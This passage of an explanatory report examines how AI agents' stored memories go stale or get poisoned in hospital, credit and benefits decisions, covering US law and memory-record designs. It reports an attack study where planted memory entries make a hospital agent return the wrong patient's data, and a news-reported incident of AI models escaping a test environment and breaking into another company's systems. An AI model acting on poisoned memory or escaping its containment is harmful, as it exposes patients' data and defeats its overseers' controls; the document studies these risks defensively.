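This system's instructions treat an old medication list as weak evidence but a recorded allergy as strong evidence, however old the record is. This cautious rule is often right, but it would give a mistaken penicillin label from infancy the same weight as a well-documented severe reaction. To tell them apart, the agent needs to know what the reaction was, when it happened and whether anyone has tested the patient since.

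### A memory shared by hospital staff

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that queries patient records and keeps one memory for all staff. The agent stores earlier questions and its solutions in this memory to help it answer similar questions later. An ordinary user tries to make the agent confuse two patients' identifiers, so that a colleague who later asks about one patient receives the other's data.

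| Legitimate entries already in memory | Most entries the agent could retrieve | Wrong patient's data, GPT-4o-mini | Wrong patient's data, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The last two rows also used more false entries, though that change alone made little difference. The researchers conclude that an established hospital system, with far more legitimate entries, would be much harder to mislead. This is plausible, but two of the six entries concerned the targeted patient. A newly admitted patient would have no such entries, so the result might be closer to the first row. The experiment used only one pair of patients and one question, about the length of an intensive care stay.

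The Llama results show the risk of testing only an agent's answers. When memory held six legitimate entries and the agent retrieved three entries, the attack got a false entry into memory almost every time, but the agent never returned the wrong patient's data. An operator checking only the answers would have seen no errors. When the agent could retrieve ten entries, more than a quarter of its answers were wrong. A routine change to a retrieval setting could therefore activate false entries that had been harmless until then.

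Sunil and colleagues also tried a defence that gives each new entry a trust score and stores only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate entries, including legitimate ones, so the agent had no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 entries, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those were malicious. The scoring even had access to the benchmark's correct answers, which a hospital wouldn't have.

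The defence also lowers an entry's score as it ages. That may suit old database queries, but if applied to medical facts, the same rule could discard a true record of a severe reaction just because it is old.

One patient's information can also leak into another's conversation without an attacker. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) rates this as possible and its impact as moderate, based on expert judgement rather than measurement. For example, one patient's condition could influence another's care plan.

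### Health assistants for consumers

People also ask health assistants about their relatives. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well memory systems handle such questions, using 20 fictional patients with chronic diseases. Some of the researchers work at Ant Group, whose health assistant has tens of millions of active users. The researchers report that memory systems in their own deployments often miss relevant entries or retrieve too many.

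In the test, each patient first had about 100 conversations about their own health. The researchers then added about 200 more, some on general medical topics and some on behalf of a parent, spouse or child. Average accuracy fell for every system. Letta, which scored highest among the memory systems, dropped from 51.2% to 41.6%, and A-Mem from 44.8% to 29.3%. The test combined both kinds of added conversation, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the relatives' information.

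Between 60% and 92% of the systems' wrong answers were confident claims rather than refusals to answer.

Sorting facts by type might help. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) describes a prototype that applies different retention rules to a stable allergy, a passing symptom and a recommendation that didn't work. The prototype also keeps facts about the user separate from shared medical knowledge. It is unclear how widely consumer products use such rules.

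Even accurate memories about the right person can lead to bad advice. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes cases where an agent repeats earlier health advice after pregnancy, ageing or a new illness has changed the person's risks. A note that a painkiller has always worked may still be true after the painkiller has become unsafe for that person.

### When a true allergy disappears

Although most penicillin allergy labels are wrong, an agent that deleted them for 1,000 people without testing could expose 50 to 100 truly allergic people to the drug. Reactions range from mild rashes to anaphylaxis, which can kill.

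Let *p* be the chance that someone with the label is allergic, *H*ᵣ the harm of giving penicillin to an allergic person, and *H*ₐ the harm of withholding it from someone who could take it. Removing the label without a test does less harm on average only if

*p* × *H*ᵣ < (1 − *p*) × *H*ₐ.

If *p* is 5%, the average reaction must be less than 19 times as harmful as going without penicillin for penicillin to be the better choice. If *p* is 10%, the limit is nine times. A mild rash could fall within those limits, while a fatal reaction to treatment for a minor infection would not. But in a life-threatening infection, going without the best antibiotic could also be fatal. A test avoids much of this gamble because it changes *p* for that patient.

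Testing doesn't remove the risk entirely. In *PEN-DEL*, a hospital programme for older adults, staff removed the allergy label from 24 patients, ten on the basis of their history and 14 after a test dose. One patient later developed tightness in the rib cage, pain on breathing and a cough, followed by an itchy rash. The team restored the label and told the patient's family doctor and pharmacy. The new entry included details of the reaction, which made it more useful than an allergy label alone.

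An agent can lose its record of a user's allergy without anyone deciding to delete it. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines assistants that run on a user's own device. To avoid reprocessing a conversation, a model stores numbers it has already calculated from the text. This store can become larger than the model within a month, so the software discards parts of it.

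In 100 conversations written for the test, users mentioned facts such as a drug allergy among requests for reminders and shopping lists. The model recalled 97% of these facts when it kept everything. When it kept only a fifth of the store, it recalled 0% to 1% with all five methods of choosing what to discard. The methods had to make that choice before a later question, such as one about antibiotics, showed which facts mattered. With the best method, the model recalled 80% when it kept three-fifths of the store, but keeping that much gives up much of the saving in space.

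In 196 of 198 failures, the assistant asked the user to repeat the missing fact. This is much safer than the confident errors in *MedMemoryBench*, though it depends on the user knowing the answer. A separate list of important facts recovered the allergy in only 51% of cases, because the model often did not classify it as important.

A correction stored without its history can also be dangerous. In an illustrative case in *StackPlanner* (2026), a parent asks whether a child who may be allergic to penicillin can take amoxicillin, a related drug. The agent's memory records that doctors have ruled out the allergy, but not how or when, and the agent strongly recommends the drug. That advice might have been reasonable if the entry had recorded a supervised test, but if the entry came from a remark that such allergies are often mistaken, the agent should have asked about the earlier reaction.

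A medical memory should therefore keep outdated facts without treating them as current. The system in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) moves them to a separate history, with the reason for the change and a link to any newer fact. An old insulin dose then remains available for questions about past treatment. On one benchmark, the system identified 53.9% of the pairs in which a new fact replaced an old one, up from 28.6% with simpler rules. It still missed almost half, so keeping a history doesn't ensure that the current facts are right.

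### The US right to request an amendment

The US health privacy rule (45 CFR 164.526) lets patients ask a healthcare provider or health insurer to amend information about them. The organisation has 60 days to act and can take up to 30 more if it explains the delay in writing. It may require a written request with a reason if it tells patients in advance.

If it accepts the amendment, it doesn't have to delete the original entry. It must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. For a penicillin label, this could include the pharmacy.

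The organisation can refuse on four grounds, each of which could matter for an agent's memory.

| Ground for refusal | How it might apply to an agent's memory |
|---|---|
| The organisation didn't create the information, unless the patient gives good reason to believe that its originator can no longer amend it | The agent wrote the summary, but the hospital might argue that the allergy came from another hospital's chart |
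| The information isn't in the "designated record set" that the rule covers | The hospital might describe the memory as a technical aid and not a patient record |
| The patient has no right to inspect the information | The entry might come from separately kept psychotherapy notes or material prepared for a lawsuit |
| The information is already accurate and complete | "Patient reports a penicillin allergy" may accurately record what the patient said, even if there is no allergy |

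After a refusal, the organisation must explain its reasons in writing and let the patient submit a statement of disagreement. It must link that statement to the disputed record and include the statement or an accurate summary when it later discloses the information. An agent could easily miss the statement if its memory held the original claim without the link.

The rule doesn't mention AI agents, but its definition of the designated record set includes providers' medical and billing records, certain insurance records, and any other records that the organisation uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals. Records that a contractor holds for the organisation also count. The definition therefore seems to cover a hospital agent's "penicillin allergy" note if the note helps determine a prescription, whatever software stores it. The shared memory that Sunil and colleagues tested is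 a less clear case, because its entries are past questions and solutions. If the agent uses an entry to answer a question that affects a patient's care, there is a good argument that the rule covers that entry too.

Even where the right applies, a correction may come too late, because an agent could use a false entry many times in 60 days. Patients also need to know the entry exists. They have a separate right to see the designated record set, but if a hospital leaves agent memory out of its response, they have little reason to suspect an error there.

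The rule generally doesn't cover an assistant that a technology company offers directly to consumers, unless the company is working for a provider or insurer. Such an assistant could keep using a penicillin allergy label after the hospital has corrected it.

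## Financial decisions: income, credit files and reasons for refusal

Before making a loan, a lender usually compares the applicant's monthly debt payments with their monthly income. Suppose an applicant's debt payments would be $2,000 a month, including the new loan. The lender's agent has a monthly income of $6,000 stored in its memory, so it calculates a debt-to-income ratio of 33%. But the applicant has since moved to a job that pays $4,000 a month, which makes the true ratio 50%. If the lender's limit is 43%, which US mortgage rules once used for a favoured class of loans, the agent approves a loan it should have refused.

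The same kind of stale fact can also cause a wrongful refusal, or make no difference.

| Income in memory | Current income | Ratio the agent calculates | True ratio | Result with a 43% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $4,000 | 33% | 50% | Wrongly approved |
| $4,000 | $6,000 | 50% | 33% | Wrongly refused |
| $6,000 | $5,000 | 33% | 40% | Rightly approved |
| $4,000 | $4,500 | 50% | 44% | Rightly refused |

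If *D* is the monthly debt and *L* the limit, the applicant needs an income of at least *D*/*L*, here $2,000 / 0.43 ≈ $4,651. A stale income changes the decision only if this threshold lies between the remembered income and the current one. An applicant with a remembered income of $6,000 could have lost up to 22% of it without changing the decision, while one at $4,700 could have lost only 1%. A lender that can't recheck every income could start with the applicants closest to the threshold, but it would miss people further away who had lost their jobs.

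A wrongly approved borrower has no refusal to appeal, and the lender may discover the mistake only when payments stop. The borrower's credit file then correctly records the missed payments, even though the loan began with the lender's error. When a lender wrongly refuses someone, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so a lender that judged its agent only by defaults would miss wrongful refusals.

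### Credit files as contestable records

The US has regulated stored facts about borrowers since the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970. Lenders and debt collectors send account information to credit bureaus, which combine it into files and sell reports to other lenders. The law gives people several ways to challenge the information in their files.

| Subject | What the FCRA requires |
|---|---|
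| Accuracy | Bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible |
| Disclosure | On request, a bureau must show people the information in their file, its sources and who recently received a report |
| Disputes | The bureau must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify |
| Return of deleted items | An item may return only if its supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the person |
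| Age | Bureaus must generally leave out most negative items after seven years and bankruptcies after ten |
| Refusals | A lender that refuses credit because of a report must name the bureau and explain the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors |

The rule on unverifiable items is especially relevant to agent memory because it makes the bureau, not the person, bear the consequences of a missing source. Under a similar rule, an agency that couldn't trace "He is employed" to anyone would have to delete the entry, without the man having to prove that he has no job. The rule on deleted items addresses the risk that agent memory will restore a deleted error from an old conversation.

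The law also requires lenders and bureaus to pass on some corrections. A lender that finds it has supplied false information must tell the other nationwide bureaus it sent that information to. If the person asks, the bureau must also notify businesses that received the report in the previous six months. But the law does less to help people reconstruct a past decision, because the disclosure shows the file at the time of the request, which may differ from what the lender saw.

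Disputes can also fail when the record used to check an item contains the same error. The credit bureau sends the dispute to the lender that supplied the item, and if that lender only checks its own account record, it will confirm the mistake.

Ordinary credit reports don't include income, so these rights wouldn't help much in the loan example. The remembered $6,000 would more likely come from an earlier application, a payslip or a conversation.

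### How often credit files are wrong

The best-known measurement of errors in credit files dates back to a December 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report to Congress. The FTC had researchers help 1,001 people review their reports from the three big bureaus and dispute any errors. About 26% found at least one potentially material error, and 21% had a report changed after a dispute. The credit score changed for 13%, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have made a car loan cheaper.

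A change to a report doesn't prove that the report was wrong, since bureaus also delete items they can't verify. People also have little reason to dispute errors in their favour, such as a missing debt, so the study provides better evidence about errors that lead to wrongful refusals than about those that lead to wrongful approvals. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC contacted participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Nearly 70% still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong.

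Consumer Reports' *A Broken System* (2021) provides newer but less rigorous figures. Of nearly 6,000 volunteers, 34% reported at least one error in their credit reports, and 11% reported an error in their account information. Many of the other errors concerned personal details such as names and addresses. People who already suspected a problem may have been more likely to volunteer.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, received more than three million complaints in 2024, over four-fifths of them about credit or consumer reporting. One person can complain several times and a complaint can be mistaken, so the total isn't a count of errors. These figures also don't show whether credit files have become more or less accurate since the FTC's study.

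### Whether an agent's memory counts as a credit file

The FCRA's duties on disclosure and disputes mainly apply to companies that assemble information about people to supply reports to others. They generally don't cover a lender's own notes about its dealings with a customer. If the lender's agent has stored an income of $4,000 from an earlier conversation, the customer probably has no right under the FCRA to see or dispute that entry. The US health privacy rule is broader in this respect, because its right to request an amendment covers records that a provider uses to make decisions about patients.

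A vendor that supplies agent memory might fall under the FCRA, depending on what it does with the information. If it pooled what agents learned at several lenders and supplied it to each of them for credit decisions, it would closely resemble a credit bureau. A vendor whose software only stored one lender's records probably wouldn't.

A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, licensed underwriting software to lenders. A couple trying to refinance their home complained that the software had wrongly attributed a foreclosure to them. The court ruled that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because lenders, not Fannie Mae, used the software to assemble and evaluate the information. The couple therefore couldn't hold Fannie Mae to the accuracy duty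 that the FCRA places on such agencies.

That ruling concerned conventional underwriting software, and a vendor that also decided which facts an agent stored or merged might be treated differently. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), submitted to a congressional hearing, notes that companies may also have to comply with the FCRA when they use AI for fraud screening. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), a research report on AI agents in finance, calls for clarifying who is responsible for errors and disputes, particularly when agents shop on consumers' behalf.

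### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have a separate duty to explain refusals, whether or not they used a credit report. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must normally tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. Saying that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards is not enough, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

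Suppose the agent's memory lists an applicant's income as $4,000, but the applicant now earns $6,000. The lender could explain the refusal as "excessive obligations in relation to income", a reason on the official sample form. This correctly describes why the agent refused the loan, so the lender may have met its duty to give reasons. But the rule doesn't generally require the letter to include the income figure, which the applicant would need in order to contest the refusal.

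If consolidation has reduced the record to "weak repayment capacity", the phrase could refer to low income, high debts or an old missed payment. Without a link to the original entries, the lender can't establish which of these led to the refusal, so it can't give a specific reason that it knows is true.

The source of the fact also affects which notice the lender owes.

| Source of the fact behind the refusal | What the lender owes the applicant |
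|---|---|
| The applicant's own statement | Specific reasons under Regulation B |
| A credit bureau's report | Specific reasons, plus the bureau's name and the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors |
| Another outside source, such as an employer | Specific reasons, plus notice of the right to ask about the nature of the information |

If an agent stored the fact without its source, the lender would be unsure which of these notices to send. Sending all the possible disclosures wouldn't solve the problem, because the applicant might dispute the file at a bureau that never supplied the fact.

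Regulation B also helps with reconstructing decisions, because it generally requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application until 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision. This seems to include any entries the agent retrieved from memory. If the agent then overwrote those entries and the lender had no decision snapshot, the lender could lose records it must keep.

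On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to AI, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still disclose the specific principal reasons for a refusal, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. Circular 2023-03 covered the use of sample forms. The same day, the bureau also withdrew guidance on showing people their files, investigating disputes and matching people by name alone, the practice behind the false terrorist alerts in Ramirez's case.

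The consumer-law organisation NCLC (2025) says the withdrawal covered 69 documents but left the underlying statutes, regulations and official interpretations unchanged. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, but they have lost an official explanation of how to do so when an algorithm makes the decision. The bureau also says that enforcing such guidance is not a priority. European courts have dealt more directly with credit scores, as the section on decision controls explains.

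States can also act against lenders. Turner Lee cites a $2.5 million settlement that Massachusetts reached with a student lender in July 2025. The state accused the lender of failing to guard against discrimination in its AI underwriting, among other violations. The case concerned bias rather than outdated facts, but it shows that lenders still face some oversight despite the federal withdrawal.

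### The limits banks place on their own agents

Several large and mid-sized US banks tightened controls on their AI agents in late 2026 by limiting which systems the agents could reach, how long they could work and which credentials they held, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The banks were reacting to the July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

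According to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, US banks have separated passwords and activity records more firmly from their AI agents, which should prevent an agent from altering the evidence of what it did. One source told Reuters that banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. Some banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a malfunctioning agent, and testing backup processes for work such as loan processing.

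The article doesn't name the banks or most of its sources, and several details come from one person, so it is better evidence of a trend than of common practice. It also doesn't establish that any bank lets an agent approve or refuse loans based on remembered facts. But the backup plans suggest that agents have some part in processing loans, and the article reports that all major US banks use agents somewhere in their business.

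These controls mainly protect against an agent that exceeds its authority. In the loan example, the agent could use its own credentials, stay within its time limit and have permission to view the applicant's file, yet still assess the loan on the wrong income. The activity record would show that it accessed the file, but not necessarily what its memory contained.

Because the agent has to read and update its memory, a bank can't protect that memory by cutting off the agent's access. The bank could instead keep a decision snapshot with the protected activity records. The snapshot would contain more customer information than an ordinary access log, so the bank would need to restrict who could read it.

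### What bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from faulty or misused quantitative models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them.

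Both parts of the loan example therefore seem to fall outside the guidance, because the agent that retrieves the old income is agentic AI and dividing debts by income is simple arithmetic. Even where the guidance applies, it isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to work out many of the problems with agents for themselves.

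In June, as banks extended AI to credit underwriting, regulators were questioning lenders about data access, governance and outside vendors, according to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The Daily Record (2026) reports that regulators were relying on existing frameworks for model risk, vendors and consumer protection, and asking whether AI tools could obtain or infer data beyond their authorised limits.

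On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Despite its title, it covers ordinary AI systems, because federal agencies adopted "super intelligence" as their term for AI after an executive order in October. The framework bases risk on the consequences of a failure rather than on technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026). By the same reasoning, a single income entry in an agent's memory deserves close attention if it can decide a loan.

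*Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second highest. One factor in the scoring is whether a bank can trace an AI output to a rationale that would suffice for a refusal notice. This factor partly restores the link between AI and specific reasons for refusal that the CFPB had made in its circulars, since withdrawn.

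The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that examiners may also consider whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions and can reverse harmful ones. After an error, the framework suggests that a bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm and independently verify that remediation is complete. If the error was a false entry in shared memory, the bank would need to identify every decision that used it.

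The OCC's AI framework doesn't create a new duty. It mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Examiners can still apply existing law, and the framework states explicitly that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) also notes that, under the framework, testing a system once may not be enough if new prompts, model updates or a vendor's modifications change its behaviour. Memory gives banks another reason to keep testing, because an agent that passes every test with an empty memory could make different decisions after a month of conversations with customers, even if nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

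When a vendor supplies the agent, the bank may be unable to run such tests or inspect the memory without the vendor's help. JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that overseeing such agents can depend on the information and capabilities vendors provide. JPMorgan suggested minimum expectations for vendors' controls and transparency.

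US regulators have proposed less prescriptive guidance on how banks manage vendors in general. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the draft would let banks match their checks to the risk of each vendor and accept some remaining risk. Comments were due by 16 November 2026, and the final guidance would not be enforceable. A bank could still require access to an agent's memory in its contract with the vendor. It would have good reason to do so before letting the agent help decide loans, because the bank would have to explain any refusal.

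## Controls on the memory itself

The simplest control is to keep changeable facts out of memory. In the benefit case, the agent would store only a pointer, such as "monthly income: see the agency's record for this household", and read the current value from that record each time it decides. On 5 May it would have read $1,900 and found the household under the $2,500 limit.

An experiment by Hu and Ramachandran supports this design. When their prompts contained the official value and no stored note, all four Qwen3 models chose the right action at least 98% of the time. Adding a note that agreed with the official value raised accuracy by at most one percentage point, while an outdated note could do harm. However, the prompts already contained the official value, whereas a deployed agent has to fetch it. Ordinary software should therefore run the query before every decision instead of relying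 on the model to request it.

A pointer removes the delay between checks, but the source itself may still lag. If incomes change at the earlier illustrative rate of 3% a month and the database runs three weeks (0.69 months) behind, reading it at every decision would still leave about 2% of incomes stale (1 − e^(−0.03 × 0.69)), compared with 3.5% under monthly checks.

The pointer fails when the official source is wrong, as the database was until 22 April. If the applicant had reported the lost income before then, the agent would have needed to remember that report and tell an official that it conflicted with the database.

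Some facts have no official source to point to. No database shows that the applicant's overtime will stop in spring, or that a neighbour thinks a man may be working. A pointer also returns only the present value, so an official who follows it in June can't learn what the agent read on 5 May. Nor does a pointer help if the summary "income above programme limit" is still in memory.

### The fields of a memory record

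Facts that have to stay in memory need a fuller record than a line of text. The table specifies such a record. The date of the applicant's message, 10 March, is invented, and the example assumes that an official corrects the entry on 20 May.

| Field | What it contains | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person or household described, separate from the account holder and the informant | The household's case number |
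| Claim | One statement with an exact value | Monthly income is $3,400 |
| Source | Who or what supplied the claim, with a link to the original words | The applicant's message of 10 March |
| Validity interval | When the claim was true in the world | From 1 March, with no known end |
| Time recorded | When memory received the entry and when another replaced it | 10 March to 20 May |
| Status | Current, superseded, disputed, unconfirmed or withdrawn | Current until 20 May, then superseded |
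| Expiry | The date after which the agent must confirm the claim before using it | 10 April |
| Derived-from links | The entries from which the agent inferred this one | None, but the summary "income above programme limit" links to this entry |

Research systems already use much of this format. *ECHO* (2026) gives each record a value, two time intervals, an unchangeable source, its relation to earlier versions and a status. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes Engram, which links each fact to the conversation turns it came from and to the fact it replaces. In the earlier experiments on lost authority, a description of the source alone did little to stop prohibited actions, which suggests adding a label for what the source can establish.

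Each stored claim's subject and type should come from fixed lists. In *LEDGER*, Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) let a language model name each property, and they warn that their software would treat "inventory" and "inventory-service" as different things. A benefits agent with the same weakness could file one figure under "income" and its correction under "monthly pay", leaving both current.

The format also has to specify which facts can have several values at once. In *TOKI* (2026), two facts contradict each other if they share a subject and a property, have different values and overlap in time. Its example is a patient whose recorded medicine is penicillin until someone enters amoxicillin. The system marks one value as current and keeps the other in an audit row. But patients often take two medicines, and people can have two jobs, so applying this rule to every property would hide true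 facts.

### Two time axes

The validity interval differs from the time recorded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first valid time, when a fact was true in the world, and the second transaction time, when the agent's memory contained it. A record with both is bitemporal. The idea is much older than AI agents. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) notes that the database standard SQL:2011 supports it, but that most applications make little use of that support.

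When the official corrects the income on 20 May, the software doesn't edit the old row. It closes that row and adds two more.

| Row | Monthly income | True from | True until | In memory from | In memory until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,400 | 1 March | No known end | 10 March | 20 May |
| 2 | $3,400 | 1 March | 31 March | 20 May | Still there |
| 3 | $1,900 | 1 April | No known end | 20 May | Still there |

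A query then needs two dates. Leaving out a technical condition, *ECHO* defines the result for a property *k* as

*S*(*k*, *t*ᵥ, *t*ₜ) = {records of *k* whose valid time contains *t*ᵥ and whose transaction time contains *t*ₜ}.

| Question an official asks in June | *t*ᵥ | *t*ₜ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was true on 5 May? | 5 May | June | $1,900 (row 3) |
| What did the agent hold on 5 May? | 5 May | 5 May | $3,400 (row 1) |
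| What was true on 15 March? | 15 March | June | $3,400 (row 2) |

The first answer means the household should have qualified, and the second explains why the agent refused it. "True" here means true as far as the agency knew in June, so a later correction could change the first answer but not the second.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proposes using such a history to check whether a decision was justified given what was known at the time. For an agency, the answer depends on whether the agent's information or the agency's counts. On 10 April neither the agent nor the database had a record of the new income, but by 5 May the agency had one and its agent didn't use it. Finding this out requires the database, as well as the agent's memory, to record both time axes.

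A system with only one time axis can make a wrong decision look right. LEDGER, a memory layer for coding agents, dates every fact from the message that reports it, so it records "we migrated last Tuesday" as a change made on the day of the message. In the benefit case, it would date the $1,900 income from 20 May. An official who checked in June what the income was on 5 May would see $3,400, and the household's appeal could fail.

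Two axes also separate stale facts from wrong ones. A stale fact stays on record with the period in which it was true, as in row 2. If the $3,400 had been a neighbour's income, the official would close row 1 and not add row 2, because the figure was never true of this household.

### Write gates

A write gate is a check that a memory must pass before the system stores it. At a minimum, it should reject an entry with no identified subject or source, and mark a claim as unconfirmed if its source can't establish that type of fact. The system would then store a neighbour's remark about someone's job as something to ask about, not as a statement of employment.

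LEDGER has one of the more complete gates. A language model proposes facts, and software first checks that each proposed value appears in the message it supposedly came from. This would catch an invented income but not a misread one. For example, if a user wrote "we no longer earn $3,400", the check would accept $3,400 as their current income because the figure appears in the message. Fixed rules then rank the source, with user messages and tool results trusted most, documents next and the agent's own statements last. A new value replaces the current one only if its source ranks at least as high. Otherwise, the software keeps the new value for audit but never retrieves it.

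The table shows how this ranking applies to the benefit case if payslips count as documents, the applicant uploads a new one on 12 April, and the agent queries the database on 22 April.

| Date | Source and rank (3 is highest) | Income | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Applicant's message (3) | $3,400 | Accepts it as current |
| 12 April | New payslip (2) | $1,900 | Marks it as disputed and keeps $3,400 |
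| 22 April | Database (3) | $1,900 | Replaces $3,400 |
| 2 May | Old payslip (2) | $3,400 | Marks it as disputed and keeps $1,900 |

The ranking correctly blocks the old payslip in May, but it also blocks the new one in April, when it was the best evidence available. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a correct new document can't override an older user statement in their system. A benefits agency would need a separate ranking for each type of fact and a person to review disputed entries.

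In tests on simulated coding projects that the researchers built themselves, a version of LEDGER that could also search the original conversation answered 91.1% of questions correctly on held-out data. A model that received the entire history answered 83.3% correctly. On 210 questions from an independent benchmark, both methods scored 74.8%, but LEDGER used only 1% as much text.

Hossain and colleagues tested a much simpler gate on their simulated benefits agent. It searches each candidate entry for fixed word patterns that suggest an attempt to override policy or deny benefits to a particular group, and it requires entries from outside sources to follow a set format. Each check took about 0.016 milliseconds. In every run under the simple eligibility rule, the gate blocked the false note about one region, and the small model's average accuracy recovered from 55.8% to 96.7%.

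Under the five-factor rule, the gate removed the note's effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 16.7% of GPT-4o-mini's targeted decisions still differed from the clean run. This difference may be ordinary variation and probably isn't a failure of the gate, because the figure fits one changed decision out of six and the model's wrongful denial rate was 25% both with the gate and in the clean run.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote the patterns for known kinds of attack. They say rewording an attack could get it past the gate. The gate also wouldn't catch honest errors, because entries such as "Household income is $3,400 a month" and "He is employed" contain no suspicious phrases even when they are wrong. It discards rejected entries without recording them, so an auditor couldn't find out whether it had blocked a legitimate note, such as emergency rules for a flooded region.

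Having a model judge each entry would handle rewording better, but it adds delay and new errors. In the hospital experiment described earlier, one scoring model rejected every entry and another accepted dozens of malicious ones.

### Rechecking old entries when new evidence arrives

A gate that checks only the new entry can let in a correct fact and leave an outdated one in place. CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built for *STALE*, also checks the old entries. When a new message arrives, a model extracts possible changes and looks for entries on the same subject, entries that the change might affect indirectly, and a few others with similar content. It then either keeps each old entry, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks the current value as unknown. If someone reports a broken leg, for example, CUPMEM should find and reconsider an earlier entry saying that they cycle to work.

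The gain with CUPMEM, from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same GPT-4o-mini model, depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Model alone, direct conflict | With CUPMEM | Model alone, propagated conflict | With CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if the old fact still holds | 30% | 91% | 9.5% | 89% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 0% | 78% | 0% | 75% |
| Needs the new fact for a task | 11% | 32% | 1.5% | 43% |

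CUPMEM's improvement on questions with a false assumption is impressive, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did far worse on them without a memory system. But a request like "process this household's claim" resembles the last type of question, on which CUPMEM still failed more than half the time and did worse than Gemini.

CUPMEM also relies on a list of fact types that the researchers fixed in advance, and each test case contains a single conflict. Because every case involves a real change, the score doesn't measure how often CUPMEM would retire a fact that was still true.

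### Settling conflicts before the model answers

If two values remain in memory, the system can label both and let the model choose, or choose one itself and give the model only that value. Hu and Ramachandran compared these approaches on cases where an old note conflicted with the official value.

| Model | Both values, no labels | Both values, with source and date | Old value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
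| Qwen3 0.6B | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Labels helped every model, but removing the old value helped more, especially in the smaller models. In a related test, marking the official value as authoritative reduced reliance on the old note by 42 and 33 percentage points in the two larger models and by 6 points or less in the others. Instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse.

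The last column is a ceiling, because the researchers already knew which value was old. A deployed system has to work that out. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested one way to do so. A model first lists every retrieved statement that matches the question, without choosing between them. Ordinary code then selects the one with the highest version number. If *R* is the retrieved text, *q* the question and *E* the model's extraction step, then

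*K* = *E*(*q*, *R*), and the answer is the value in *K* with the highest version number.

They used the benchmark of numbered facts described earlier and gave each method the same ten retrieved passages.

| Method, with GPT-4o-mini | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the longest histories |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matches, then a model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
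| The model lists the matches, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

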